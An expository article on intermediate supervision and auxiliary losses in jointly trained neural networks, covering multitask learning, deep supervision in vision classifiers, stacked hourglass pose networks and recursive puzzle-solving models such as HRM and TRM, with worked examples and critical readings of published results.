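# Intermediate supervision and auxiliary losses in jointly trained neural networks

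## What an intermediate loss is and what it changes in training

In intermediate supervision, the designer trains a neural network by scoring something inside it as well as its final answer. The extra score can make the network more accurate. It can also make the network produce a readable intermediate result, such as a transcript, a map of the road or a list of concepts. Researchers have trained networks this way since about 1990 and now do so in computer vision, speech recognition, language modelling and automated driving.

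To translate spoken Spanish into written English, engineers can use a pipeline, a chain of separately built modules that pass defined outputs to one another. A speech recognizer turns the audio into Spanish text, and a translation model turns that text into English. Anyone who reads Spanish can check the intermediate text. But the translation model receives only this text, including any errors the recognizer made. The recognizer's training also doesn't distinguish errors that ruin the translation from errors that don't affect it.

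The alternative is a single network that translates audio into English. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the training data contain no correct values for them. *Learning Internal Representations*, the 1986 chapter that made the standard training method widely known, points out that a hidden unit is simply one more input to an output unit.

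To train a network, engineers define a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and computes how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many examples. The main loss is the loss on the output that the system is built to produce. Training is end-to-end when the gradient of the main loss adjusts all parts of the system together.

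End-to-end training addresses the pipeline's weakness, since errors in the English now change even the weights nearest the audio. However, the system no longer produces the Spanish text. Something like a transcript may well exist inside the network, but only as thousands of unlabelled numbers. Intermediate supervision is a compromise in which engineers keep the single network and the main loss, attach a small extra network (an auxiliary head) to a hidden layer, and train that head to output the Spanish words.

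### The joint objective

The loss on the head's output is an auxiliary loss, and training minimizes a weighted sum:

L = L_main + Σₖ λₖ Lₖ

Each Lₖ is an auxiliary loss, and the designer chooses its weight, λₖ. At λₖ = 0, the auxiliary loss has no effect. If the auxiliary and main losses conflict, a larger weight shifts training toward a better transcript and away from a lower main loss. A weight of 1 does not necessarily give the two losses equal influence, because their scales can be quite different.

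If the head sits on layer K, the layers from the input up to K receive gradients from both losses, and the layers above K receive a gradient only from the main loss (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision*). In the speech system, the transcript loss therefore directly changes how the network processes sound, but it affects the translating layers only indirectly, by changing their input.

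Methods differ in which targets they use and at what depth. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (Li, Zia and colleagues, 2018) covers most of them with one formula, which assigns each target its own depth in the network. With one target at the end, the formula reduces to ordinary training. If all the targets sit on the last hidden layer, it describes multitask learning. If every hidden layer is trained on the final answer's label, or a close variant of it, the formula describes deep supervision in the strict sense. The 2022 review uses "deep supervision" more broadly, for any loss on a hidden layer. The 2018 paper's own method puts different concepts at increasing depths, with the coarse ones early, so that a network estimating the 3D shape of an object has to get the object's orientation right first.

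### A worked example

A network with two weights, w and a, is enough to show what an auxiliary loss does. Its hidden value is h = w·x and its output is a·h. The only training example has x = 1 and a target of 4 for the output, which the main loss uses. The auxiliary loss uses a target of 1.5 for h. Both losses are half the squared error.

Suppose first that a is fixed at 2 and only w can change. The main loss alone gives w = 2, so that the output is exactly 4. Now add the auxiliary loss with λ = 0.5:

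L = ½(2w − 4)² + 0.5 · ½(w − 1.5)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(2w − 4) + 0.5(w − 1.5) = 0, so w = 8.75 / 4.5 ≈ 1.94, and the output drops to about 3.89. Between w = 1.5 and w = 2, the two losses push w in opposite directions, a small case of gradient conflict. Raising λ to 4 moves the solution to w = 1.75 and lowers the output further, to 3.5. In this example, readability reduces accuracy, and the designer can only choose by how much.

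If a can change too, the network can set w = 1.5 and a = 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.67, and both losses fall to zero for any value of λ. In the first version, the extra loss reduced accuracy because the later layer could not adapt. An extra loss need not reduce accuracy if the layers above it can adapt to the changed intermediate value and still produce the right answer.

When both weights are free, every pair whose product is 4 gives the same main loss, including w = 1 with a = 4 and w = 2 with a = 2. The auxiliary loss narrows these to one pair. *Extra output biased learning* (Yu and Simmons, 1990) describes the benefit of extra outputs in the same way, as additional constraints that specify the allowable function more precisely. On this account, how much they help depends on the overlap between the functions that fit the main target and the functions that fit the extra one.

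In the two-weight network the choice makes no difference to predictions, since every such pair computes 4x. It can matter a lot in a slightly richer network. Li, Zia and colleagues give a toy case in which each layer replaces negative results with zero. The true process has a hidden value of 3x − 2 and an output equal to the hidden value minus 7. The training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the correct output for all of them is 0. A rival network, with hidden value x − 1 and output three times the hidden value minus 10, also gives 0 every time. At x = 4 the true answer is 3 and the rival still gives 0; at x = 5 they give 6 and 2. No amount of staring at the training outputs would separate them. The hidden values would, because they run 1, 4, 7 in the true process and 0, 1, 2 in the rival. (The paper prints other hidden values, but these follow from its own parameters.)

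Even so, the hidden labels determine only the first layer. A second layer that subtracts 8 or 20 instead of 7 would fit the same three examples perfectly. Intermediate labels rule out some wrong networks, but many others still fit the data.

### Three ways to wire in the transcript

The losses can't determine whether the English translation depends on the Spanish transcript. How the network is connected determines whether it can, and there are three possible arrangements.

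With a *side head*, no later layer takes the transcript as input. The hidden layer feeds the head and the translating layers separately. The transcript loss may have shaped that hidden layer during training, but the English translation cannot depend on the head's output, so deleting the head after training would leave every translation unchanged.

A side head also has its own weights, so its output is weaker evidence about the hidden layer than it seems. Suppose the two-weight network has a side head that computes b·h, and a stays fixed at 2. Then w = 2 and b = 0.75 satisfy both losses. The head outputs the required 1.5, but the hidden value is still 2, the same as with the main loss alone.

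In a *pass-through intermediate*, later layers read the transcript along with other hidden features. The 2022 review puts such designs in a separate category, where the network joins the supervised output back onto its main stream of features or multiplies the two together. The English output can depend on the transcript, but it doesn't have to. Training may leave the weights on the transcript close to zero, so that the network takes everything from the other features, which is called a bypass.

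In a *bottleneck*, the transcript is the only input to the later layers, as h was in the original two-weight example. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which the connections make the English output depend on the transcript. The later layers still might not use it as a transcript, because the numbers that encode the words can also carry other information (leakage).

Designers can also use a *stop-gradient*, an operation that passes values forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back. In the two-weight example, a stop-gradient between h and the output leaves the output equal to a·h but prevents the main loss from changing w, so the auxiliary loss alone sets w to 1.5. If a is fixed at 2, the output is then 3, short of the target of 4. If a is trainable, the output gets back to 4.

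In the speech system, the same placement lets the translating layers use the transcript, but the layers that produce it do not learn from translation errors. This protects the transcript's meaning but gives up part of the purpose of end-to-end training. If the stop-gradient is instead between the hidden layer and a side head, the head learns to predict the Spanish words from the hidden layer, and the rest of the network trains as if the head were not there.

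### What the readable output can carry

A bottleneck raises a question about capacity, and the usual measure for it is mutual information. In plain words, the mutual information between two things is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the two are independent. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

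The Spanish words *vienes mañana* mean "you're coming tomorrow" with a falling pitch and "are you coming tomorrow?" with a rising pitch. If half the recordings of these words are questions and the pitch always distinguishes them, the audio carries one bit about which English sentence is right, while a transcript without punctuation carries none. Later layers that receive only that transcript have to guess, however they are trained, because both recordings reach them in the same form. They can rescale or rearrange what they receive, as in the worked example, but they can't restore a distinction that the intermediate value has dropped. A pass-through design avoids this problem because the other features can carry the pitch, and a side head avoids it too.

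High mutual information between the readable output and the answer, however, is not evidence that one produced the other. The transcript from a side head will share a great deal of information with the English translation because the network computes both from the same recording, even though the translating layers never use the transcript.

### Hints and multitask learning

The idea of training a network to meet extra requirements goes back to work on "hints" around 1990. Abu-Mostafa, who did much to develop the idea, defines hints in *Hints* (1995) as properties of the target function that the designer knows independently of the training examples. His earlier paper, *Hints and the VC Dimension* (1993), analyzes two types. An invariance hint states that a certain change to the input should not change the output. A catalyst hint is closer to intermediate supervision because the network also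 learns a second function that is useful for the first.

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, turned this into a general method and tested it. His networks had one hidden layer shared by several outputs, of which he cared about only one or two. In a simulated road-following task, the main output was the steering direction, computed from a single row of 32 pixels. Eight extra outputs included the position of the road's edges and whether it had one lane or two. With these extra outputs, the steering error was 0.058, about 16 per cent lower than the 0.069 of the best network trained on steering alone with the same images. Networks trained only to steer often made little use of lane markings, which are small and not always present. Training an output to locate the centreline forces the hidden layer to represent it, and the steering output can then use that representation.

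Caruana tested whether extra outputs help for a reason unrelated to the content of their labels, such as adding noise to training. He shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which keeps their overall distribution but breaks their connection to the images. The advantage disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from the content of the labels, at least on the problems he tried. His earlier paper, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, traces the benefits to one cause, the 
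summing of gradients from the different outputs at the shared hidden layer. He calls one result of this eavesdropping. A feature that is hard to learn from the main task may be easy to learn from another, and once it exists in the hidden layer, the main task can use it. The catalyst hint is the simplest case, in which the extra task is to learn the feature itself.

In another experiment, Caruana used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to train networks to predict, from what doctors know before admission, which patients were at low risk of dying. The records also held 35 lab results that are usually available only after admission, so he could not use them as inputs. Training the networks to predict these results as extra outputs, which were discarded after training, cut the error by about 6 to 12 per cent, though the difference was statistically significant at only three of the five cut-offs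 he tested. He also tried predicting the lab results first and feeding the predictions in as inputs, which is closer to a pipeline, and reports that this did not help as much. The experiment used only one dataset, and he gives no figures for the comparison, but it shows that an intermediate target can be useful even when no later part of the model uses the prediction.

Extra tasks do not always help. Adding one more output to the pneumonia network improved its selection of the very safest patients but appeared to make it slightly worse on larger groups. Caruana advised testing extra tasks on each problem, because some of the biases they introduce help and others hurt.

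### Three claims that need separate evidence

People recommend intermediate losses for three reasons, and often give all three in the same paragraph as though they were inseparable.

One is easier training, which means the network learns faster, ends up more accurate, or needs less data. A comparison with and without the auxiliary loss can test this if the size and settings are tuned equally well for both versions. All of Caruana's results are of this kind. He lists accuracy, speed of learning and intelligibility as separate possible benefits, but says the 1997 paper is concerned only with accuracy.

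Another purpose of an intermediate loss is to produce readable output, in this case a Spanish transcript. The test is whether the transcript matches what the speaker said in recordings the network was not trained on. A network can pass this test and still translate no better than it did without the transcript head.

The last claim is that the readable output explains the decision, meaning that the network produced its translation *because of* the words in the transcript. This claim matters most to someone who wants to check or correct the system, and neither of the other two supports it. With a side head, it is false by construction, however accurate the transcript is. With a pass-through design, it might be true, but nobody can tell from the transcript alone. Testing it requires changing a word in the transcript by hand, running the later layers again and checking whether the English changes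 accordingly.

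## Attaching classifiers to the hidden layers of a vision network

An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each class, such as "husky" or "teapot". Deep supervision is easy to try here because the class label used to score the final prediction can also be used to score one made halfway through the network.

The networks in this section are convolutional. Each layer slides small filters across a grid of numbers and writes the results to new grids, called feature maps. Every few layers, the network halves the width and height of the grid, a step called downsampling. Early layers therefore hold fine detail about small patches of the picture, while late layers hold coarse information about all of it.

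To add deep supervision, the designer picks one or more hidden layers and attaches a head to each. A minimal head averages each feature map over the grid and applies one linear layer, which gives a score for every class. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct class. For a picture of a husky, a head that gives "husky" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one that gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. During training, the designer multiplies each head's loss by its weight and adds it to the main loss. These are side heads, so the designer can delete them after training, and the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without them.

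### Vanishing gradients

Researchers first added such heads because deep networks were hard to train. To find how the first layer affects the loss, backpropagation multiplies together the effects of all the layers in between. If h₁ is the output of the first layer and h_D the output of the last, then

∂L_main/∂h₁ = (∂L_main/∂h_D) · (∂h_D/∂h_{D−1}) · … · (∂h₂/∂h₁)

Suppose the network has 20 layers and each factor after the first halves the gradient. By the time the gradient reaches the first layer, 19 halvings have cut it to about two millionths of its size, and the first layer hardly learns. This is the vanishing gradient problem. (If the factors are larger than one, the gradient explodes instead.)

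If a two-layer head is attached to layer 8, its gradient passes through the two layers of the head and seven layers of the network, so it is halved nine times, to about 0.002. That is about a thousand times larger than the gradient from the final output, or about 300 times larger if the head's loss has a weight of 0.3. Layers 9 to 20 get no gradient from the head, but they are closer to the main loss.

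### A loss on every hidden layer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, put a classifier on every hidden layer. They worried that pushing hidden layers to predict the class might interfere with the final output, so they made each "companion" loss count only above a threshold, γ. The term for layer m is

αₘ · max(0, ‖wₘ‖² + ℓₘ − γ)

where ℓₘ is the head's classification loss, wₘ its weights and αₘ the weight of the whole term. Once the head is good enough, the term is zero and stops affecting the network. They also sometimes shrank αₘ as training went on, though they thought this might not matter much.

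On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the companion losses cut the error from 0.50 to 0.39 per cent, or 11 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits. The gain was larger when training data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error was 9.78 per cent, compared with 10.41 for Network in Network, the earlier design that Lee and colleagues built on. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 34.57 compared with 35.68. These were record results in 2014 and have since been beaten, but the comparisons are still useful. Lee and colleagues also found that gradients in the first convolutional layer had 4.55 times the variance of those in an ordinary network, which is consistent with more of the training signal getting through.

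On MNIST, though, the network ended at the same training error, 0.03 per cent, with and without the companion losses. The heads helped it only with digits it had not seen, and a stronger gradient doesn't obviously explain that.

The paper also argues mathematically that companion losses are compatible with the main loss. If the head on some hidden layer classifies well, all the later layers could copy that layer's values forward, and the final classifier could copy the head, so at least one network satisfies both losses. This is true, but it only guarantees a final classifier as good as the hidden one, and the purpose of adding layers is to do better. The proof that training converges faster then assumes that both losses have the same best weights. Lee and colleagues call their analysis loose, and later results with simple heads on deeper networks cast doubt on the assumption of shared best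 weights.

They also claimed that their method makes hidden layers more transparent. As evidence, they showed first-layer feature maps for ten example images, which look more intuitive than those of an ordinary network. This is a visual judgement of the features and gives no evidence about why the network chose a class.

### Two heads in GoogLeNet

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, attached auxiliary classifiers to only the third and sixth of the nine "Inception modules" in their 22-layer network, GoogLeNet. Each module runs filters of several sizes side by side. GoogLeNet won that year's classification contest on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The team reasoned that fairly shallow networks already did well on ImageNet, so the features in the middle of a deep network should be good enough to tell classes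 apart.

Each head averages a 14 × 14 grid down to 4 × 4, reduces it to 128 feature maps, and passes the result through a layer of 1,024 units to the 1,000 class outputs. During training, dropout randomly sets 70 per cent of the 1,024 values to zero, and each head's loss is given a weight of 0.3. Going by these dimensions, the two heads together hold about 6.4 million weights, nearly as many as the rest of the network, but the finished classifier doesn't need them.

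GoogLeNet won the contest with a top-5 error of 6.67 per cent, which is the share of images for which the right class was not among its five best guesses. That result combined seven networks and 144 crops of each image, while one network with one crop had an error of 10.07 per cent. Neither figure isolates the effect of the heads. The team ran control experiments after the contest and found that the effect was around 0.5 per cent, and that one head was enough to achieve it.

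### Choosing the layer by the size of its gradient

Neither design came with a general rule for where to put the heads. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, proposed one that anyone can apply in a few minutes:

1. Train the network for 10 to 50 steps with the main loss alone.
2. Plot the mean size of the gradient at each hidden layer.
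3. Attach a head just after the layer where the mean falls below 10⁻⁷.

In their network with eight convolutional layers, this happened at the fourth. In a network with 13, the gradient decayed every three or four layers, so they put heads after the fourth, seventh and tenth. The weight on the heads' losses started at 0.3 and fell to zero by the end of training, which left only the main loss. They found that early feature maps were too noisy for a simple classifier, so they gave each head a convolutional layer and several fully connected ones.

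On ImageNet, the eight-layer network with a head had a top-1 error (the share of images where its best guess was wrong) of 33.8 per cent, against 34.7 without one. On Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, test accuracy rose from 53.8 to 55.7 per cent. These figures are also dated, and the two networks differed in more than the head. The team started the network without a head from a shallower network they had already trained, and the network with a head from random weights. The head therefore made a tedious procedure unnecessary, and accuracy improved slightly, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the head from that of the starting weights. The 13-layer network had a lower error, 31.8 per cent, but the team trained it only with heads.

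The threshold of 10⁻⁷ also depends on the initial weights. Wang and colleagues used small random values, as in AlexNet (2012). A different starting scale could change where the gradient vanishes, or prevent it from vanishing. Li and colleagues still recommend placing heads where the gradient is near zero, and warn that heads on too many layers can make a network converge too quickly and generalize worse.

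### A different explanation in the Inception-v3 paper

A year after GoogLeNet, two of the nine researchers behind it largely gave up their original explanation of why its auxiliary classifiers helped. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, which introduced Inception-v3, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) compared training with and without an auxiliary classifier. The two accuracy curves looked virtually identical until both networks were already accurate. The network with the auxiliary classifier pulled ahead only near the end of training, reaching a slightly higher plateau. If the classifier mainly helped by getting gradients to early layers, the benefit should have appeared early in training, when those layers had most to learn. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two auxiliary classifiers, the one best placed to help the early layers, also did not hurt the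 final result.

They concluded that the heads act as regularizers, constraints that stop a network from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. As evidence, they reported that the main classifier did better when the head contained dropout or batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of images. Batch normalization in the head raised top-1 accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. This evidence is fairly weak, because regularizing the head could help even if the head doesn't regularize the network. The MNIST result supports their view better, because there the training error stayed the same while the test error fell.

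Sun, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy*, report a result that fits the regularizer account less well. They replaced half the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random wrong ones, which cut a standard network's accuracy from 94.62 to 82.07 per cent. Adding ordinary auxiliary classifiers lowered it further, to 80.47 per cent. A regularizer should make wrong labels harder to memorize, but here each added classifier was another output trained to reproduce them. So the regularizer account probably explains some of the gains on clean data but shouldn't be treated as a general law. The older account may also have been right for Wang and colleagues' networks, where the gradients did vanish.

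### When early layers learn the class too soon

The early layers of a vision network find edges and textures, which later layers combine into parts and objects. If a minimal classifier head is attached to an early layer, training can lower the head's loss only by making that layer's features directly predictive of the class. The layer may then lose fine detail that does little for an immediate prediction but that later layers could have used.

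Sun and colleagues found that attaching simple classifiers at two intermediate points of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, lowered its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by 1.17 percentage points. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) similarly warns about simple classifiers in very deep networks.

One remedy is a deeper head, which can do some of the later layers' work so that the early layer doesn't have to. Sun and colleagues built heads from the same blocks as the main network. These heads raised accuracy by 0.60 points when attached at the same two places where simple heads had lowered it.

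These heads also had matched downsampling, meaning every path from the input to a classifier halves the grid the same number of times. Without this, a head on an early layer has to classify the object from a grid that is still too fine, with no features that cover the whole picture. *Knowledge Transfer via Dense Cross-Layer Mutual-Distillation* (2020) describes how to do this in a ResNet by giving the earlier head its own smaller copies of the network's last two stages. Sun and colleagues changed depth and downsampling together, so the 1.77-point gap between their simple and better heads measures the combined effect.

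Their main proposal was a loss that makes the classifiers agree with one another. If fₘ and fₙ are the class probabilities from two of the classifiers, it adds

−Σₖ fₘ(k) log fₙ(k)

where the sum runs over the classes k. A stop-gradient on fₘ makes it a fixed target, so that classifier n learns to match classifier m. Applying the same loss with m and n swapped makes each learn from the other. The ordinary label for a husky treats "Eskimo dog" and "teapot" as equally wrong, but another classifier's probabilities can show that the picture looks much more like an Eskimo dog than a teapot.

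With this loss, ResNet-18's gain over ordinary training rose from 0.60 to 2.38 points. Unexpectedly, most of the gain came from the shallower classifiers teaching the deeper ones, which produced a gain of 2.22 points. When only the deeper classifiers taught the shallower ones, the gain was 0.50, slightly less than with no agreement loss. This raises doubts about the more obvious approach of pulling the hidden classifiers towards the deepest one's predictions, which *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (2022) describes in its survey of earlier work.

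Agreement helps only if the heads are good. Sun and colleagues tried five designs on a 32-layer ResNet with CIFAR-100, where the network without heads had an error of 29.97 per cent:

| Design of the heads | Error with heads (%) | Error with heads and agreement loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling and two fully connected layers | 31.85 | 35.09 |
| The same plus one convolutional layer | 30.24 | 32.52 |
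| Narrow blocks | 29.52 | 29.18 |
| Shallow blocks | 29.39 | 28.69 |
| The full design | 29.89 | 26.81 |

With the weakest heads, the agreement loss makes results much worse, presumably because the final classifier is trained to match their poor predictions. Without the agreement loss, the most elaborate heads barely improve on having no heads, and shallower heads do better.

The gain also depended on where the heads were attached. With the agreement loss, a single head improved ResNet-18 by 1.76 points at an earlier location and 1.42 at a later one, and two heads together improved it by 2.38. Adding a third head even closer to the input reduced the gain to 2.06.

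Adding the heads and agreement loss increased ResNet-18's training time from about 20 hours to about 37. Both versions made the same number of passes through the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the ordinary network could have done with the extra 17 hours of training.

*Contrastive Deep Supervision* offers a more radical remedy, replacing the classification target at hidden layers with a contrastive one. The training procedure makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The head turns each copy into a list of numbers, and the loss is low when the two lists from one picture are similar and differ from the lists for other pictures. An early layer can do well at this by finding features that survive cropping and recolouring, without having to identify a husky. This is a sensible response to the problem, but a fair test of it has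 to keep the heads the same and change only the target, given how much the design of the heads changed Sun and colleagues' results.

### What remains of the original purpose

*The Shallow End* (2016) points out that the training signal could still fade in networks with auxiliary classifiers, and that those networks stayed below 25 layers. Two other inventions dealt with vanishing gradients more directly. Batch normalization keeps the values in each layer from steadily shrinking or growing. Residual connections, which give ResNets their name, add a block's input x to the output F(x) of its layers, so the block computes x + F(x). The derivative of this sum is 1 + F′(x), which stays close to one when F′(x) is tiny. With 19 such factors in place of the 19 halvings in the earlier example, the gradient would reach the first layer largely intact.

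In 2019, Sun and colleagues wrote that ResNets with hundreds of layers had no trouble converging and that modern image classifiers rarely used auxiliary heads. Their results suggest that the heads still help slightly more in very deep networks. In a ResNet with 1,202 layers, adding heads without the agreement loss gained about 1.7 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.08 to 0.92 points in the shallower networks they tried. The heads in the deepest network had a different shape, so depth may not fully explain the larger gain.

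The method became more popular outside classification. Li and colleagues found that the yearly number of papers on deep supervision rose between 2016 and 2021. In 2025, the machine learning conference AISTATS gave *Deeply-Supervised Nets* its Test of Time award. In their talk there, *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) listed systems it had influenced. These systems date from 2015 to 2023, so the list is better evidence of lasting influence than of what engineers built in 2025 or 2026.

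Several of these networks do segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. Deep supervision suits this task because the target is an image. Designers can train the network at several scales by shrinking the correct label map to fit a coarse hidden layer or enlarging the head's output to fit the map. According to the talk, deep supervision markedly improved UNet++, a medical network that outlines livers and lung nodules in scans. Attention U-Net, another medical network, uses it to make the feature maps at each scale distinguish between kinds of tissue. PSPNet, which labels street and indoor scenes, uses an auxiliary loss to make training easier.

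Object detectors also use deep supervision. YOLOv7, from 2023, trains its auxiliary heads on coarser labels than the main head, which gives them an easier task. The talk cites YOLOv7 as evidence that deep supervision can improve networks that already converge well. NAS-FPN keeps its intermediate heads after training so that it can stop early and return the detections from one of them when time is short.

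The talk also includes Convolutional Pose Machines, which locate a person's joints in several stages, with a loss on each stage. Later stages take the earlier predictions as input and refine them, as in stacked hourglass networks, so the intermediate outputs are part of the main network rather than side heads.

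## Supervising every round of a network that refines its own answer

In some networks, early predictions feed into later stages, unlike those of GoogLeNet's auxiliary classifiers. Each prediction is a complete answer, and the training loss compares every one with the same target.

### Drafts of a pose

*Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation* (Newell, Yang and Deng, 2016) describes such a network, which finds a person's joints in a photograph. For each joint, it outputs a heatmap, a 64 × 64 grid giving the probability that the joint is at each point. The target heatmap has a small bright spot at the joint's true position, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and target heatmaps.

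An hourglass is a module that shrinks its feature maps to 4 × 4, where a small filter can relate a hand to a foot on the other side of the picture. It then enlarges them again, adding back the finer detail it kept at each size. The full network has eight hourglasses in a row, connected like this:

1. A small head turns an hourglass's features into heatmaps, one per joint.
2. During training, a loss compares these heatmaps with the true joint positions.
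3. Another layer converts the heatmaps back into 256 feature maps.
4. The network adds these to the hourglass's other features and to the features that went into it. The sum is the input to the next hourglass.

The heatmaps are therefore a pass-through intermediate, like the draft transcripts in speech recognizers that use self-conditioned CTC. A later hourglass receives the whole draft pose, so it can correct a left knee that an earlier one labelled as the right knee. Newell and colleagues show examples of such corrections, including some where the early heatmaps placed joints on the wrong person.

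To measure what the intermediate losses contributed, they compared networks of about the same size, with one large hourglass or two smaller ones, and with or without the extra losses. Stacking and intermediate losses each helped separately, and the combination worked best. They published this result as training curves, without giving numbers, and describe the gain from stacking alone as modest. A single hourglass is also poorly suited to testing intermediate losses. The network represents the whole body only at its narrow waist and doesn't combine that representation with fine detail until near the end, so it has no good point partway through for making a draft prediction.

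They also compared networks with two, four and eight hourglasses, again at about equal total size. Final accuracy was 87.4, 87.8 and 88.1 per cent, and accuracy halfway through was 84.6, 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. The eight-hourglass network was nearly as accurate at its midpoint as the two-hourglass network was at its end. But more hourglasses also meant more losses, so these figures don't separate the effect of adding hourglasses from the effect of adding losses. *Rethinking on Multi-Stage Networks for Human Pose Estimation* (2019) describes the leading methods of its time as typically single-stage, so the best pose networks did not go on needing several stages.

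### One network, many rounds

Each of the eight hourglasses has its own weights, and the gradient runs back through all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, instead used the same weights in every round and cut the gradient between rounds. Their model, HRM, solves puzzles such as Sudoku. It has a low-level module that updates its state often and a high-level module that updates its state less often, an arrangement they took from neuroscience. Training on one puzzle goes as follows:

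1. Start with the puzzle and a fixed initial state for each module.
2. Run the low-level module twice and the high-level module once, then do the same again.
3. Decode a complete answer from the high-level state and compute its loss against the correct solution.
4. Update the weights immediately, using only this loss.
5. Apply a stop-gradient to both states and carry them into the next round.

This repeats for up to 16 rounds. A second head learns to predict whether the answer is already right, so that training can move on to another puzzle early. HRM updates the weights after each round instead of adding up the losses first, as the joint objective described earlier does, so each round starts with slightly different weights from the last.

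The stop-gradient saves memory. Backpropagation needs the values each layer produced on the forward pass, so its memory use grows with the number of layers it goes back through. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) counts 384 layers in 16 rounds of HRM. Wang and colleagues also block the gradient inside each round, so it passes through only the last update of each module. Training then stores values from only eight layers at a time, and 16 rounds need no more memory than one.

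In exchange, a round can't learn from its effect on later rounds. Round 3 might help most by marking the cells that have only two possible digits, without filling any in. Those marks would help round 4, but the gradient of round 4's loss doesn't flow back to the computation that made them. Useful notes may still appear as a by-product, but each round trains only to lower its own loss, which means finishing the puzzle as soon as possible.

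Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut with a theorem about states that have settled. If running the network on a state z* gives back z*, then z* is a fixed point, and the exact effect of the weights θ on it is

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

where F is the network's update, I is the identity matrix, and J measures how much a small change in the incoming state changes the outgoing one. HRM replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I. If J were the single number 0.1, the correct factor would be 1.11, and using 1 would do little harm. If J were 0.9, the correct factor would be 10. The theorem also requires the state to have settled, and Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that it has. HRM makes only four updates before the ones that receive a gradient, and the HRM paper's own plots show the states still changing after many more.

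### A smaller network with a longer gradient

Jolicoeur-Martineau's alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. It carries a state y, which encodes the current answer, and a state z, which holds something like working notes. In each pass, the network updates z six times, using the puzzle, y and z, and then updates y once, using y and z. A round has three passes, and the gradient goes through all seven updates of the third pass only. As in HRM, training then scores the answer, updates the weights, applies a stop-gradient to both states and starts the next round.

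The main test was Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. A good solver program has to backtrack 22 times on average to solve one. HRM solved 55.0 per cent of the test puzzles and TRM 87.4 per cent. TRM's score fell to 56.5 per cent when the gradient went through only the last two updates in each round, as in HRM. Sending the gradient through more updates takes more memory, and training ran out of memory with 12 updates of z instead of six. Both versions kept the stop-gradient between rounds, so the comparison does not measure its effect.

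### Where the gain comes from

HRM combines a two-level architecture with repeated supervision, and the HRM paper emphasizes the architecture. In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested these components separately. Each puzzle gives two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes the main figures from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Supervising many rounds instead of one raised accuracy from 19 to 39 per cent. Using the two-level architecture instead of an ordinary network raised it only from 35.7 to 39.0 per cent. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, describes a similar result on Sudoku, where eight layers run repeatedly as one block did about as well as HRM's two groups of four.

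This is good evidence against the two-level explanation, but weaker evidence that supervision itself produced the 20-point gain, because each extra loss in HRM comes with an extra round of computation.

Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, removed even more of the structure. At each step, their model applies a layer picked at random from a small pool to a single state. With scoring after each of 32 rounds, it solved 87.2 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme, against 87.6 per cent in their own run of TRM. Using the random order in TRM raised its score to 89.2 per cent, so a carefully designed order of computation seems unnecessary.

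The result also complicates Jolicoeur-Martineau's case for carrying y and z separately. TRM's accuracy fell from 87.4 to 71.9 per cent when it carried only one state, yet the random model also carries only one. The random model used twice as many rounds, each half as long, so more frequent scoring may have compensated for the missing second state.

Without repeated supervision, the random model memorized the Sudoku training puzzles and did badly on new ones. Mohamud and Ravanelli also trained it on difficult mazes without any intermediate scoring. It found the shortest path in 82.9 per cent of them with the 16 steps used in training, and in 87.1 per cent with 24 steps at test time. TRM, with repeated supervision, reached 85.3 per cent. Repeated supervision therefore mattered a great deal for Sudoku but was unnecessary for the mazes, although both tasks had 1,000 training examples.

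The extra rounds may help more during training than at test time. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles, the random model scored 47.4 per cent with all 32 rounds at test time and 45.8 per cent with only two. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) similarly finds that TRM reaches most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. This closely resembles the regularizer account of auxiliary classifiers, in which the extra losses improve the weights and the extra predictions matter less. On Sudoku, however, extra computation at test time does help.

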